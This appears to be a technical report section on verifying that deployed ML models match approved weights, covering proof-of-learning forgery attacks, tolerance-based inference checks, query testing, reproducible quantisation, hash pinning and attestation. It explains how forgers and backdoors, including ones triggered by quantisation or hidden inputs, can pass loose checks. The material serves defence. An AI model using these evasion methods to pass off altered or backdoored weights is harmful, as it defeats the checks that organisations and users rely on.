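Testing the quantised file would be more direct. The malicious behaviour in these experiments needed no secret phrase to trigger it, so an approver who asked the four-bit Llama model a few dozen ordinary questions would have noticed how often it mentioned McDonald's. Tests of the full-precision model, however thorough, would have found nothing wrong. If the company runs the four-bit file, the security team should test that file and record its digest.

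## Checking a model by recomputing or querying it within a tolerance

When a model runs on another company's server, a customer can judge it only by its outputs. She can repeat the computation that produced them or send the model test questions, usually allowing a margin for rounding differences.

### Repeating parts of a training run

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) proposed an early scheme of this kind in *Proof-of-Learning*. Developers would keep a record of their training that others could check to see who had trained a model. The record could settle a dispute over a stolen model or show that a hired contractor had done the work.

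Training adjusts the weights in thousands of small steps, each based on a batch of examples. The developer saves the weights every k steps and records the examples and settings used in between. A verifier loads one saved copy, repeats the next k steps, and compares her result with the next saved copy. She accepts if the distance between them is at most a threshold δ.

A verifier who repeats the training can't require an exact match, because small rounding differences grow as training continues. Jia and colleagues trained two image classifiers for 78,000 steps each, then repeated the training with the same starting weights and the same examples in the same order. They divided the distance between the original and the repeat by the distance between two independently trained models. On this scale, 0 is a perfect repeat, and 1 means the repeat is no closer to the original than an independently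 trained model would be.

For the smaller classifier, ResNet-20, the error was 0.001 after a single step but 0.955 after the whole run. Software settings that remove some of the randomness lowered the full-run error to 0.569, but they slowed training and reduced accuracy by more than one percentage point. They didn't help the larger classifier, ResNet-50. The verifier therefore has to check short stretches of training, with δ above the largest error from honest recomputation and below the distance between unrelated models.

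To save work, the verifier checks only the few largest updates in each pass through the training data. Jia and colleagues reasoned that updates from honest training tend to be small, so a forger's shortcuts would show up as unusually large ones.

### Forged training records

*"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) describes how a forger who has stolen a model's final weights can invent a training record with less computation than training requires. The starting weights must look random, so the forger draws random values and puts the largest where the stolen model has its largest weight, the second largest where it has its second largest, and so on. These weights pass a statistical test for randomness but are unusually close to the stolen ones.

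Next, the attacker divides the path between the two sets of weights into steps shorter than the tolerance δ. He alters the training images, too slightly for anyone to see, until training on them hardly changes the weights. A verifier who repeats a stretch of training gets almost the same weights she started with, and these are within δ of the next saved copy.

On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, forgeries with between 1,000 and 4,000 steps passed and took less time than honest training. On the harder CIFAR-100, the range was 1,300 to 1,700 steps. A faster version of the attack widened both ranges.

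Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), a team that included several of the scheme's inventors, disputed part of this in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*. The CIFAR-100 attack used a k of 100 and a δ of 0.1, but the verifier chooses these values. When Fang and colleagues made both about ten times smaller, the attack no longer worked.

They then found a simpler attack that does work with small thresholds. The forger again spaces his invented copies closely, but he records a learning rate of almost zero. The learning rate controls the size of each training step, so training barely moves the weights whatever the data, and he can use random data. If the start is one unit from the stolen weights and δ is 0.008, he can save 200 copies spaced 0.005 apart. The verifier's result is always about 0.005 from the next copy, which is within δ, so she accepts every one.

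The attack passed on both classifiers with δ at 0.008, even though the verifier checked every update. Each invented copy took about as much computation as running the model once, compared with about 300 runs for 100 steps of honest training.

This attack succeeds entirely because of the tolerance. A second attack by Fang and colleagues works because the verifier checks only the largest updates. The forger computes five genuine updates in each pass, using a high learning rate to make them the largest, and invents the rest. A verifier who checks the five largest finds nothing wrong. The verifier could counter this by checking random updates, chosen after the forger submits the record, but that wouldn't stop the first attack.

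Fang and colleagues also tried a threshold that depends on the size of the update. If g is the recorded change in the weights and g′ is the change the verifier computes, she accepts only if

‖g − g′‖ < min(‖g‖, ‖g′‖).

In the example, g has length 0.005 and g′ is almost zero, so the limit is almost zero and the forgery fails. This rule stopped every attack known at the time, but it is still loose, because two updates of equal length can point nearly 60 degrees apart and pass. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody can currently prove such a scheme secure, partly because there is no adequate model of how hardware noise affects training.

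Some later systems avoid the threshold by making training exactly repeatable. One approach fixes the order of operations on every type of processor. Another computes at high precision and records how the trainer rounded each result. Suppose the trainer's machine gets 0.12349 and the verifier's gets 0.12351. Rounded to three decimals, these would normally become 0.123 and 0.124. If the record shows that the trainer rounded down, the verifier also rounds down, and their weights stay identical. The verifier should follow the record only when its own value is very close to a rounding boundary, or a dishonest trainer could steer the result with false records.

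### Limits on each operation

The most careful argument for a tolerance is about running a model rather than training it. In *TAO*, Yao, Su and colleagues (2026) consider a customer who pays a provider to run a published model. The provider might save money by secretly using a smaller or more heavily quantised model. Anyone with the published weights can rerun the request, but different graphics cards give slightly different results.

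Yao and colleagues set a limit for each operation in the network, such as a matrix multiplication. The rules of floating-point arithmetic provide one kind of limit. In 32-bit arithmetic, a single rounding changes a result by at most a fraction u = 2⁻²⁴, or about 6 × 10⁻⁸. If a computer adds n numbers one after another, the error in the total is at most

γ × (|x₁| + |x₂| + … + |xₙ|), where γ = (n − 1)u / (1 − (n − 1)u).

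For 4,096 numbers of magnitude 1, this comes to about 1. An error that large would require nearly every rounding to go the same way. If the rounding errors are independent and average zero, the total error stays below about 0.06 with at least 99.93 per cent probability.

Real differences are usually smaller still. Yao and colleagues ran each model on four types of NVIDIA graphics card with 50 inputs and recorded how much each operation's results differed. They multiplied the largest differences by three as a safety margin. For language models, the measured errors were 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the theoretical limits.

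A provider's result stands unless someone challenges it within a set time. Suppose a challenger reruns a model with 4,000 operations and gets an output that differs from the provider's by more than the measured limits. The provider splits the operations into two consecutive groups and commits to the values that pass between them. The challenger picks the first group whose results are too far from her own, and the provider splits that group. After about 12 rounds, they reach a single operation whose inputs they agree on.

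If the provider's result for that operation falls outside the theoretical limit, the provider loses a deposit. Otherwise, a committee can rerun the operation and vote on whether the result falls within the tighter measured limit. The vote works only if most of the committee is honest.

In this approach, the two sides trace their disagreement to its source, so they don't need loose worst-case limits on how far an error might spread through the whole network.

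### The cost of checking

The settings that TAO needs slowed Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-weight language model, by 0.3 per cent. Across the four models tested, the challenger needed between 0.39 and 1.24 times the computation of one run of the model to follow a dispute to its end. This excludes the full run she must already have done to discover the disagreement.

Yao and colleagues therefore expect people to check only some requests and rely on penalties for the rest. If they check 5 per cent of requests and miss one fraud in a thousand among those, they catch 4.995 per cent of frauds. The penalty would then have to be more than 20 dollars to deter a provider who saves a dollar by cheating on a request.

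That could deter someone who only wants to save money. But an attacker who wants to change one important answer might accept a 5 per cent risk of losing his deposit, and the false answer would be accepted in the other 95 per cent of cases.

### Attacks that stay within the limits

Yao and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows all the limits. He makes small changes to the results of individual operations, using the same kind of calculation as in training to find the changes that do most to alter the final answer. He then trims each change to fit the limit. For every input, they ranked the possible wrong answers by how far their scores were behind the model's first choice, divided the ranking into fifths, and picked a random target from each. These are the shares of attacks that succeeded, with ranges across the five groups:

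| Limit on each operation | BERT-large | ResNet-152 | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theoretical, worst case | 14.6–58.6% | 0% | 6.4–12.6% |
| Theoretical, independent errors | 0% | 0% | 0.6–2.4% |
| Measured | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Measured, three times looser | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Every honest computation stays within the worst-case limits, but an attacker can also deviate substantially without exceeding them. The measured limits worked much better against attackers, who failed in all 1,250 attempts on each model.

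But the zeros partly reflect how the targets were chosen. Qwen3-8B has a vocabulary of roughly 150,000 tokens, so a target picked at random from even the closest fifth is rarely the model's second choice. The published averages imply that targets in that group started about 18 points behind the first choice. Within the measured limits, the attacker narrowed this gap by an average of 0.77 points.

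Many real choices are closer than that. If a model gives its first choice a probability of 50 per cent and its second 30 per cent, their scores differ by ln(50/30), or 0.51. An attacker who could shift these scores by 0.77 as well could reverse their order. The experiment is good evidence that an attacker can't force an arbitrary answer, but it doesn't rule out his deciding a close call between "yes" and "no".

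Yao and colleagues acknowledge that tolerated differences may change such choices, and suggest agreeing in advance on a rule for breaking near-ties. The rule would need to define "near", and two machines running the model correctly could still differ on whether borderline scores meet that definition.

Honest runs caused no disputes in 1,000 trials per model, which is consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 0.3 per cent. A new graphics card or software version could raise that rate, because its rounding might fall outside the recorded limits until someone measures it. The tests used 32-bit arithmetic, but providers usually run language models with 16 bits or fewer, which makes rounding errors larger.

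### The weights still need an exact check

TAO tolerates differences only in the arithmetic. The model's owner commits to the network's weights and structure with SHA-256 hash trees, and the challenger reruns the request with exactly those weights. The attack study assumes that the attacker can't change the weights. TAO therefore checks the computation of a model that has already been approved, so the engineer can't use it to decide whether to load her file.

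A provider could still secretly run altered weights. A challenger would notice only if she reran a request where the alteration pushed some result outside the limits. A dormant backdoor might change almost nothing on ordinary requests and pass every time they were checked. But rerunning a request tests the actual answer the customer received, so if the customer's request contained the trigger and a challenger reran it, a large change in the answer would show up.

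*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) describes a more efficient way to recheck a language model's answers. While the model writes, the provider records a compressed summary of its largest internal values, using 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. The verifier runs the finished text through her own copy of the model and checks that its values are close to the recorded ones. This is faster than generating the text because she can process all the tokens at once. In the published tests, the method detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision, with no false alarms. Those changes are much larger than an edit to six weights, and an edit that moved the internal values no more than rounding does would pass.

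### Questions chosen to expose changes

Some customers can't rerun every request but have a trusted copy of the model they uploaded. The cloud company could send them the digest of the original file while running a different model, so they need to test the running model itself. *VerIDeep* (He, Zhang and Lee, 2018) proposes a way to do this. Customers prepare a few inputs whose outputs are especially sensitive to changes in the weights, and record their own copy's answers. They later send the same inputs to the cloud and compare the answers.

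The choice of input matters. Suppose a simple model's output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. If x₂ is 0, changing w₂ doesn't affect the output. The larger x₁ and x₂ are, the more a small change in either weight affects the output. Parts of a deep network can similarly be inactive for a given input, so He and colleagues choose a set of inputs that together activate as many parts as possible. These inputs also look ordinary, which makes it harder for the cloud company to recognise a test.

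A 2018 paper on image classifiers reports detecting more than 99 per cent of tampered models with fewer than ten queries. The tampering included hidden triggers, training on malicious examples, and compression to save storage. The result was useful at the time against attackers who didn't know the test inputs.

An attacker who learns the test inputs can change the weights in many ways without changing the answers. In the two-weight model, if the customer always tests with x₁ = x₂ = 1, the attacker can raise w₁ by 0.1 and lower w₂ by 0.1, and the answer stays the same. Nine queries to a classifier with ten categories return 90 numbers, but even the small ResNet-20 has about 270,000 weights. To a first approximation, the attacker can move the weights in at least 269,910 independent directions without affecting any of the answers. The test therefore depends on keeping the inputs secret, but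 the customer reveals them to the cloud company each time she uses them.

A dishonest cloud company could also keep the original model and use it for every request except those that contain a trigger. The customer's test inputs would then get the original model's answers. He et al. exclude this case by assuming that the company runs the model faithfully, and suggest other methods, such as secure hardware, to ensure that it does.

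Testing more requests helps only with ordinary ones. If a model gives the expected answers to 3,000 randomly chosen requests, the customer can be 95 per cent confident that it would do so for at least 999 in 1,000 requests of the same kind. But if a backdoor's trigger is a sequence of four words from a list of 10,000, there are 10¹⁶ possible sequences, and she has almost no chance of choosing the right one. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that an attacker can build a backdoor that no feasible set of queries will reveal.

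Tests of this kind are better at exposing providers who degrade a model to save money. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) tests whether many sampled answers from a commercial service follow the same distribution as answers from the published weights. Of 31 services offering Llama models, 11 failed. The test doesn't identify whether a failure comes from quantisation, a different template or some other change.

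### Making the results identical

A verifier doesn't need a tolerance if honest machines always produce the same bits. One obstacle is that servers process requests in batches, and the software may add numbers in a different order when the server is busy than when it is quiet. The same request can therefore produce different rounding errors.

In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Thinking Machines Lab reported asking a large Qwen model the same question 1,000 times and getting 80 different answers, even though the settings always selected the most likely token. After the researchers rewrote the main operations so that the order of additions didn't depend on batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

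This made the model slower. In a separate test with Qwen3-8B, the standard software completed 1,000 requests in 26 seconds. The first repeatable version took 55 seconds, and an improved one took 42, about 60 per cent longer than the standard software. TAO's 0.3 per cent slowdown is far smaller, but its settings only make runs more consistent on one type of machine, so the tolerance has to cover differences between machines. Batch-independent operations don't guarantee that two types of graphics card will produce the same results either, so the verifier may need the same hardware as the provider.

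A provider can give the verifier a cryptographic proof that he ran the agreed computation, and she can check the proof in seconds without rerunning the model. According to Yao and colleagues, producing a proof takes tens of seconds for a small image classifier and tens of minutes for a large language model, and can require up to a terabyte of memory. Most of these proof systems replace floating-point numbers with integers, so they prove a slightly different computation from the one providers normally run.

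If the software gives exactly repeatable results, a provider can publish a digest of a model's output scores, and a verifier with the approved weights can rerun the request and compare digests. An attacker then can't pass off a change as rounding error or switch between two nearly tied tokens undetected. The comparison still covers only the requests the verifier reruns, and if she compares only the text, altered weights that produce the same words will pass.

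## Accepting a legitimately changed model with exact checks

Repeatable software lets a verifier compare a model's outputs exactly, with no margin for rounding. Exact checks can also accommodate legitimate changes to a model's files. Repackaging, fine-tuning and quantisation all change the digest, but someone can record the result of the change in advance, recompute it, or have trusted hardware attest to it. The verifier still requires an exact match, and whoever wants the change accepted does most of the extra work.

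### A separate digest for every variant

The simplest method is to treat each changed model as a new one. Suppose the engineer's company wants to run its approved model in 16-bit form on servers and in four-bit form on laptops. The security team quantises the model once, tests the four-bit file, and adds its digest to the list of approved files. Everyone else downloads that file. Another processor might have produced slightly different bytes, but this doesn't matter because nobody repeats the conversion.

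A longer list hardly weakens the check. With 1,000 approved digests, each file an attacker tries has 1,000 chances of matching, which reduces the search from about 2²⁵⁶ attempts to about 2²⁴⁶. The list takes 32 kB. A similarity threshold loose enough to admit all 1,000 variants would also admit countless files that nobody had tested.

Each additional variant needs storage and its own tests. A model with 7 billion weights takes up about 14 GB in 16-bit form, and a version in a common four-bit format adds another 4 GB. A company therefore has reason to approve only the two or three formats it uses, rather than all 23 that a publisher may offer. Egashira and colleagues built models that misbehave only after quantisation, so the tests are worth running in any case.

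Spoczynski and Melara say that a typical company may have to verify dozens of variants a day, and that this could take hours of processor time. But their estimate for 10,000 models implies a hashing speed at which one processor would hash fifty 100 GB models in 30 to 60 minutes.

Each service should accept only the variant it is supposed to run. Kliukovkin proposes writing the expected digest into the service's configuration, a practice called pinning. For a model with many files, the configuration holds the manifest's digest. If the server records which models it has verified, he wants it to identify them by digest and never by download address, because the files at an address can change.

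### Hashing tensors in a fixed form

Repackaging changes a model's files but not its weights. For example, a publisher might split one large file into several, store the layers in a different order, or update a description. The approver can record a new digest each time, or avoid this by hashing the contents in a fixed, or canonical, form.

A model file stores its weights in tensors, which are tables of numbers, usually several for each layer. For each tensor, the approver's program records the name, the number format, the shape, and a digest of the values in an agreed order. It then sorts these entries by name and hashes the list. The final hash does not depend on the order in which the tensors are stored or the number of files they occupy.

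Leaving out any of these details would give an attacker an opening. The six values 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 could form a table with two rows or three, so the digest of the values doesn't determine the shape. The number format matters because the same 16 bits can represent 1 in bfloat16 and 1.875 in float16. Without the names, an attacker could swap two tensors of the same shape undetected.

Liu and Tsai compared tensors this way when they rebuilt published GGUF files, so that file paths in the metadata wouldn't cause mismatches. The method can also help when a conversion program is updated. In one test, a newer version produced the same tensors as an older one but different metadata.

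Their comparison suited an experiment on quantisation, but it would not be enough to authorise loading a model. GGUF metadata also holds the tokenizer and the chat template, so a verifier who hashed only the tensors would accept a file with a malicious template. She should hash all the metadata except a short list of fields known to be harmless, such as the file path. If a new version of the format adds a field, the digest changes and someone has to examine the new field. If she instead listed the fields to include, the new field would go unchecked.

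The checking program and the loading program must also interpret the file the same way. If a file contains two tensors with the same name, one program might read the first and the other the second, so the checking program should refuse such files. A more cautious verifier could write the contents she has checked into a new file, record its ordinary SHA-256 digest, and load only that file.

A canonical form can sometimes remove numerical differences too. For example, Liu and Tsai suggest that the conversion program could store every block of zeros the same way, which would remove the harmless differences they found between two processors. The check is still exact, because it accepts only files that restore to identical weights. A canonical form doesn't help with quantisation itself, which changes the weights.

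### Binding an adapter to its base model

Developers often fine-tune a large model without changing its original weights. The most common method, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, trains a small additional file called an adapter. If W is one of the base model's tables, the running model uses

W′ = W + sBA,

where B and A are narrow tables from the adapter and s is a scaling factor. For a W with 4,096 rows and columns, B might have eight columns and A eight rows. The adapter then stores 65,536 numbers for this table instead of 16.8 million, or 0.4 per cent as many.

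Exact checking then takes fewer resources, because the digest of the base model stays the same. One hundred adapters of this size, each covering every table of a model with 7 billion weights, take up about 5.6 GB in 16-bit form. One hundred complete fine-tuned copies would take up 1.4 TB.

But separate signatures on the base and the adapter don't show that they belong together. An attacker could combine an approved adapter with an earlier release of the base model, from before its safety training. Both signatures would be valid, although nobody had tested that combination. Spoczynski and Melara therefore want checks on adapters to preserve a cryptographic binding to the base model.

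A short signed record can provide this binding. It would contain the scaling factor and the digests of the base model's manifest, the adapter, the tokenizer and the chat template. The scaling factor belongs in the record because doubling it would change the model without altering the base model or adapter files. The loading program would reject any combination without a record.

The number of records can grow quickly if users can load several adapters at once. Ten adapters give 45 possible pairs and 1,023 combinations of any size. Spoczynski and Melara say that current attestation systems can't efficiently cover models that a service assembles from several parts as it runs. A company can still use exact checks by approving only the combinations it needs.

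Some companies merge the adapter into the base weights to make the model run faster. Merging involves rounding, so the merged file could depend on the software that made it. The company can keep the adapter and base weights in separate files or approve the merged file as a new variant.

### Re-deriving a quantised file

The engineer's company can't always make its own variants. It may want to use a four-bit file that someone else published, and to know that the file came from weights it trusts. Liu and Tsai propose a protocol for this, modelled on reproducible builds. In a reproducible build, independent parties compile the same source code and check that they get the same program. More than 96 per cent of the packages in one release of Debian, a version of Linux, pass such tests, even when the testers deliberately vary the conditions.

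A signature on the quantised file shows who converted it, but not that it came from the weights the developer signed. To check that, someone has to repeat the conversion and compare the digests.

Liu and Tsai write the conversion as

Q = T(W, θ, C, M; E),

where Q is the quantised file and T is the conversion program. The converter signs a manifest that commits to all five inputs:

| Input | What the manifest needs | Why the verifier needs it |
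|---|---|---|
| Source weights, W | Digest of the full-precision file | To start from the weights she trusts |
| Recipe, θ | Number format of every tensor | The format's name alone reproduced none of 23 files for one model |
| Calibration data, C | Digest of the exact importance matrix, with a copy available | A recomputed matrix gave a different model |
| Build environment, E | Program release, compiler settings and, where it matters, processor type | Different builds can choose different scales |
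| Other files, M | Digests of the tokenizer, chat template and metadata | These can change the model's behaviour without changing its weights |

Independent rebuilders download the inputs, repeat the conversion, and compare the digest of their output with that of the published file. They sign the result, whether or not the digests match, and post it in a public log that nobody can delete from. For a model with 7 billion weights, a rebuilder has to download 14 GB of source weights, but one rebuild can serve everyone who uses the file because they can look up the result in the log.

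If honest conversions always produce the same file, a single honest rebuilder can expose an altered file. Users still have to decide whose reports to trust, because a dishonest converter could post false matches under several names. They could require matches from a few organisations they know, and refuse the file while any mismatch is unexplained. A malicious rebuilder could delay a good file by posting a false mismatch, but others could repeat the conversion to settle the dispute.

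The verifier doesn't need a threshold even if honest conversions can produce a few different files. Suppose the only unknown is whether the converter's program fused certain operations. She can run the conversion both ways and accept the published file if it exactly matches either result. This works only if she can list all the plausible environments, which Liu and Tsai could not do for the older release of llama.cpp.

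### Making the conversion repeatable

A simpler solution is to switch off fusing with the compiler option "-ffp-contract=off". As described earlier, this made the files from Liu and Tsai's two computers identical in all four formats. To see whether it harmed the model, they compared two four-bit versions of a model with 1.5 billion weights on a standard collection of text. The perplexity was 10.750 with fusing off and 10.744 with the default setting, an increase of 0.06 per cent. The difference of 0.006 is close to its standard error of 0.005, so it could be due to chance. They did not test other models, formats or tasks in this way.

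In July 2026, a developer opened pull request 25353 to make this setting the default for llama.cpp's quantising code. It was still open in September 2026, according to Liu and Tsai. Anyone who compiles the program can already choose the setting, but a user who downloads a quantised file usually can't tell whether the publisher used it.

The manifest must still record the environment, because a new release of the program may search for scales differently and the processor type can affect blocks of zeros. Liu and Tsai want GGUF files to record the release and build settings automatically. They also point to SLSA, a framework for describing how developers build software. Its general fields could hold the calibration data and build settings, but it doesn't require them.

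The open-source tool ggufpacker already packages the inputs to a conversion and publishes attestations that different machines get the same result. Liu and Tsai say this works for files built with fusing off. Most k-quant files built earlier need a correction that lists where the rebuilt and published files differ, and the tool can't attest those files. Applying the correction reproduces the published file exactly, including any edits an attacker made.

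The importance matrix remains a weak point. Liu and Tsai could not recreate a publisher's matrix exactly from the sample text. Their two computers also produced matrices that differed by about one part in 45,000, and switching off fusing on the Arm computer did not change its matrix. The publisher may have used hardware or software that they didn't test. A company that doesn't trust a publisher's matrix could compute its own once, keep the file, and use it for every conversion.

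Converters also usually supply their own full-precision GGUF file instead of using the developer's original. Rebuilding from that copy doesn't show how the converter made it. Liu and Tsai tested this earlier step on only one repository, where they reproduced the published full-precision file exactly from the developer's original. That extends the chain back to weights the developer could sign.

Re-derivation can't make a bad source safe, so the company still has to test the quantised model before approving it.

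### Attestation when nobody can repeat the work

Fine-tuning can take too much computation to repeat, and it can give a different result each time. Quantisation on graphics processors may also vary between runs. For changes like these, Liu and Tsai suggest attestation from a trusted execution environment, a part of a computer designed to protect a program from interference by other software on the same machine.

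The hardware first measures the conversion program, usually by hashing it. The program then hashes its inputs, runs the conversion, and hashes the result. A key protected by the hardware signs a statement containing all these digests. The verifier checks that the signature comes from genuine hardware, that the program is one she has approved, and that the source model's digest matches her recorded reference. She can then add the result's digest to her list and check that the downloaded file's digest matches it exactly.

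Unlike with re-derivation, she also has to trust that the hardware's isolation works, that nobody can forge its statements, and that those statements correctly identify the program and settings that ran. If an attacker extracted a signing key from one of the chips, he could sign a false statement about any file. A suspicious verifier couldn't check the statement by repeating the conversion herself, as she could with re-derivation.

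Someone must also examine the conversion program, because the hardware can show that a particular program ran on particular inputs, but not that the program works properly. A poisoned quantiser like the one in the rounding attack described earlier would still receive a valid attestation. Liu and Tsai leave attestation as a fallback for future work and don't prove that a system built on it would be secure.

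They cite two projects that take this approach further. *Attestable Builds* (Hugenroth, Lins and colleagues, 2025) uses trusted hardware to produce verifiable programs without independent rebuilds. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) lets a model advance towards release only if someone can verify the claims about its training and release.

Large models pose a practical difficulty because they normally run on graphics processors. Intel's TDX isolates a whole virtual machine (a simulated computer) from the cloud company's software. Intel has also specified an extension, TDX Connect, that would add graphics processors to the protected area. The attestation that Spoczynski and Melara plan for their system depends on this extension.

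### What the engineer should do about her file

The engineer's file is identical to the approved one in 99.99 per cent of its bytes, but its digest doesn't match. She should refuse to load it but keep a copy, because overwriting the file would destroy the evidence of what happened. Nobody should open the copy with software that might run code inside it.

She should next check that she is comparing the file with the right record. Kliukovkin lists stale references among the causes of a mismatch, along with corruption, compromised storage, and addresses that now lead to different files. Someone may have approved a new version and updated the server but not the digest in her deployment settings. If a signed record for that version contains her file's digest, she can ask whoever manages the deployment to update the settings.

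If no record matches, she goes back to the archived copy of the approved model that she used for the byte comparison. She hashes it, confirms that the digest equals the recorded one, and deploys it. Without an archived copy, she could download the model again and check it the same way. Users then get the approved model, and she can investigate the other file without pressure to accept it.

To investigate, she compares the digests of individual files, then of individual tensors, and finally the bytes in any tensor that differs. If the weight file is 14 GB, 0.01 per cent of it is 1.4 million bytes, and their positions may suggest a cause:

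| What differs | Likely cause | How to test the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| About 340 whole blocks of 4,096 bytes | Faulty disk or interrupted copy | Check the disk's error records and copy the file again |
| A file path or description | Repackaging | Confirm that all the tensors and every other field match exactly |
| Scales and codes scattered through most quantised tensors | Rebuild on a different type of processor | Repeat the build and compare digests |
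| A few weights, or one token's row | Deliberate edit | Find out who wrote the file and when |
| The chat template | Local customisation or an attack | Read the new template and ask who changed it |

Similarity scores are useful at this stage. If she doesn't recognise the file, a lineage fingerprint like Bin Adil and Aamir's could identify the model it most resembles, and so which record to check. If the file is quantised, many tiny changes would suggest a rebuild with a different fusing setting. In Liu and Tsai's comparison of two such builds, 73 per cent of the differing bytes were in the codes.

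These scores help her decide which explanation to test first, but an attacker can imitate the expected pattern. He could rebuild the model on an Arm computer and hide a targeted edit among the ordinary differences, so that the file looks like an honest rebuild. She can rule out an edit made after the conversion if she repeats the build with the same settings and gets exactly the same digest as the file on the server. If even one tensor differs, she still has to explain the difference.

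The company's response depends on the cause of the mismatch. If a disk failed, the company replaces the disk and the recorded digest stays the same. If a colleague rebuilt the model, the company can delete the new file or use it. If it chooses to use the file, the colleague documents the source weights and build settings, someone else repeats the build, and the security team tests the result. The team then signs a record with the new digest and the reason for the change.

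The engineer should not be able to approve the new digest herself. Kliukovkin's design assumes that attackers can't change the expected digest in the service's configuration, and an employee under pressure to finish a deployment shouldn't be able to change it either. Requiring the security team to sign each new reference takes some time, but it ensures that someone other than the engineer has examined the file.

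If someone altered the file deliberately, the company can use its SHA-256 digest to search other servers for exact copies and can add the digest to a blocklist. It should also check the recorded references against every model that the same person or account could have changed, because the attacker may have made a slightly different edit to each one.

Sometimes the engineer won't find the cause, since the logs may no longer exist or the colleague who built the file may have left the company. The engineer doesn't have to prove that the file is malicious to reject it. The approved copy is already running, so the company can keep the unexplained file as evidence and never load it.
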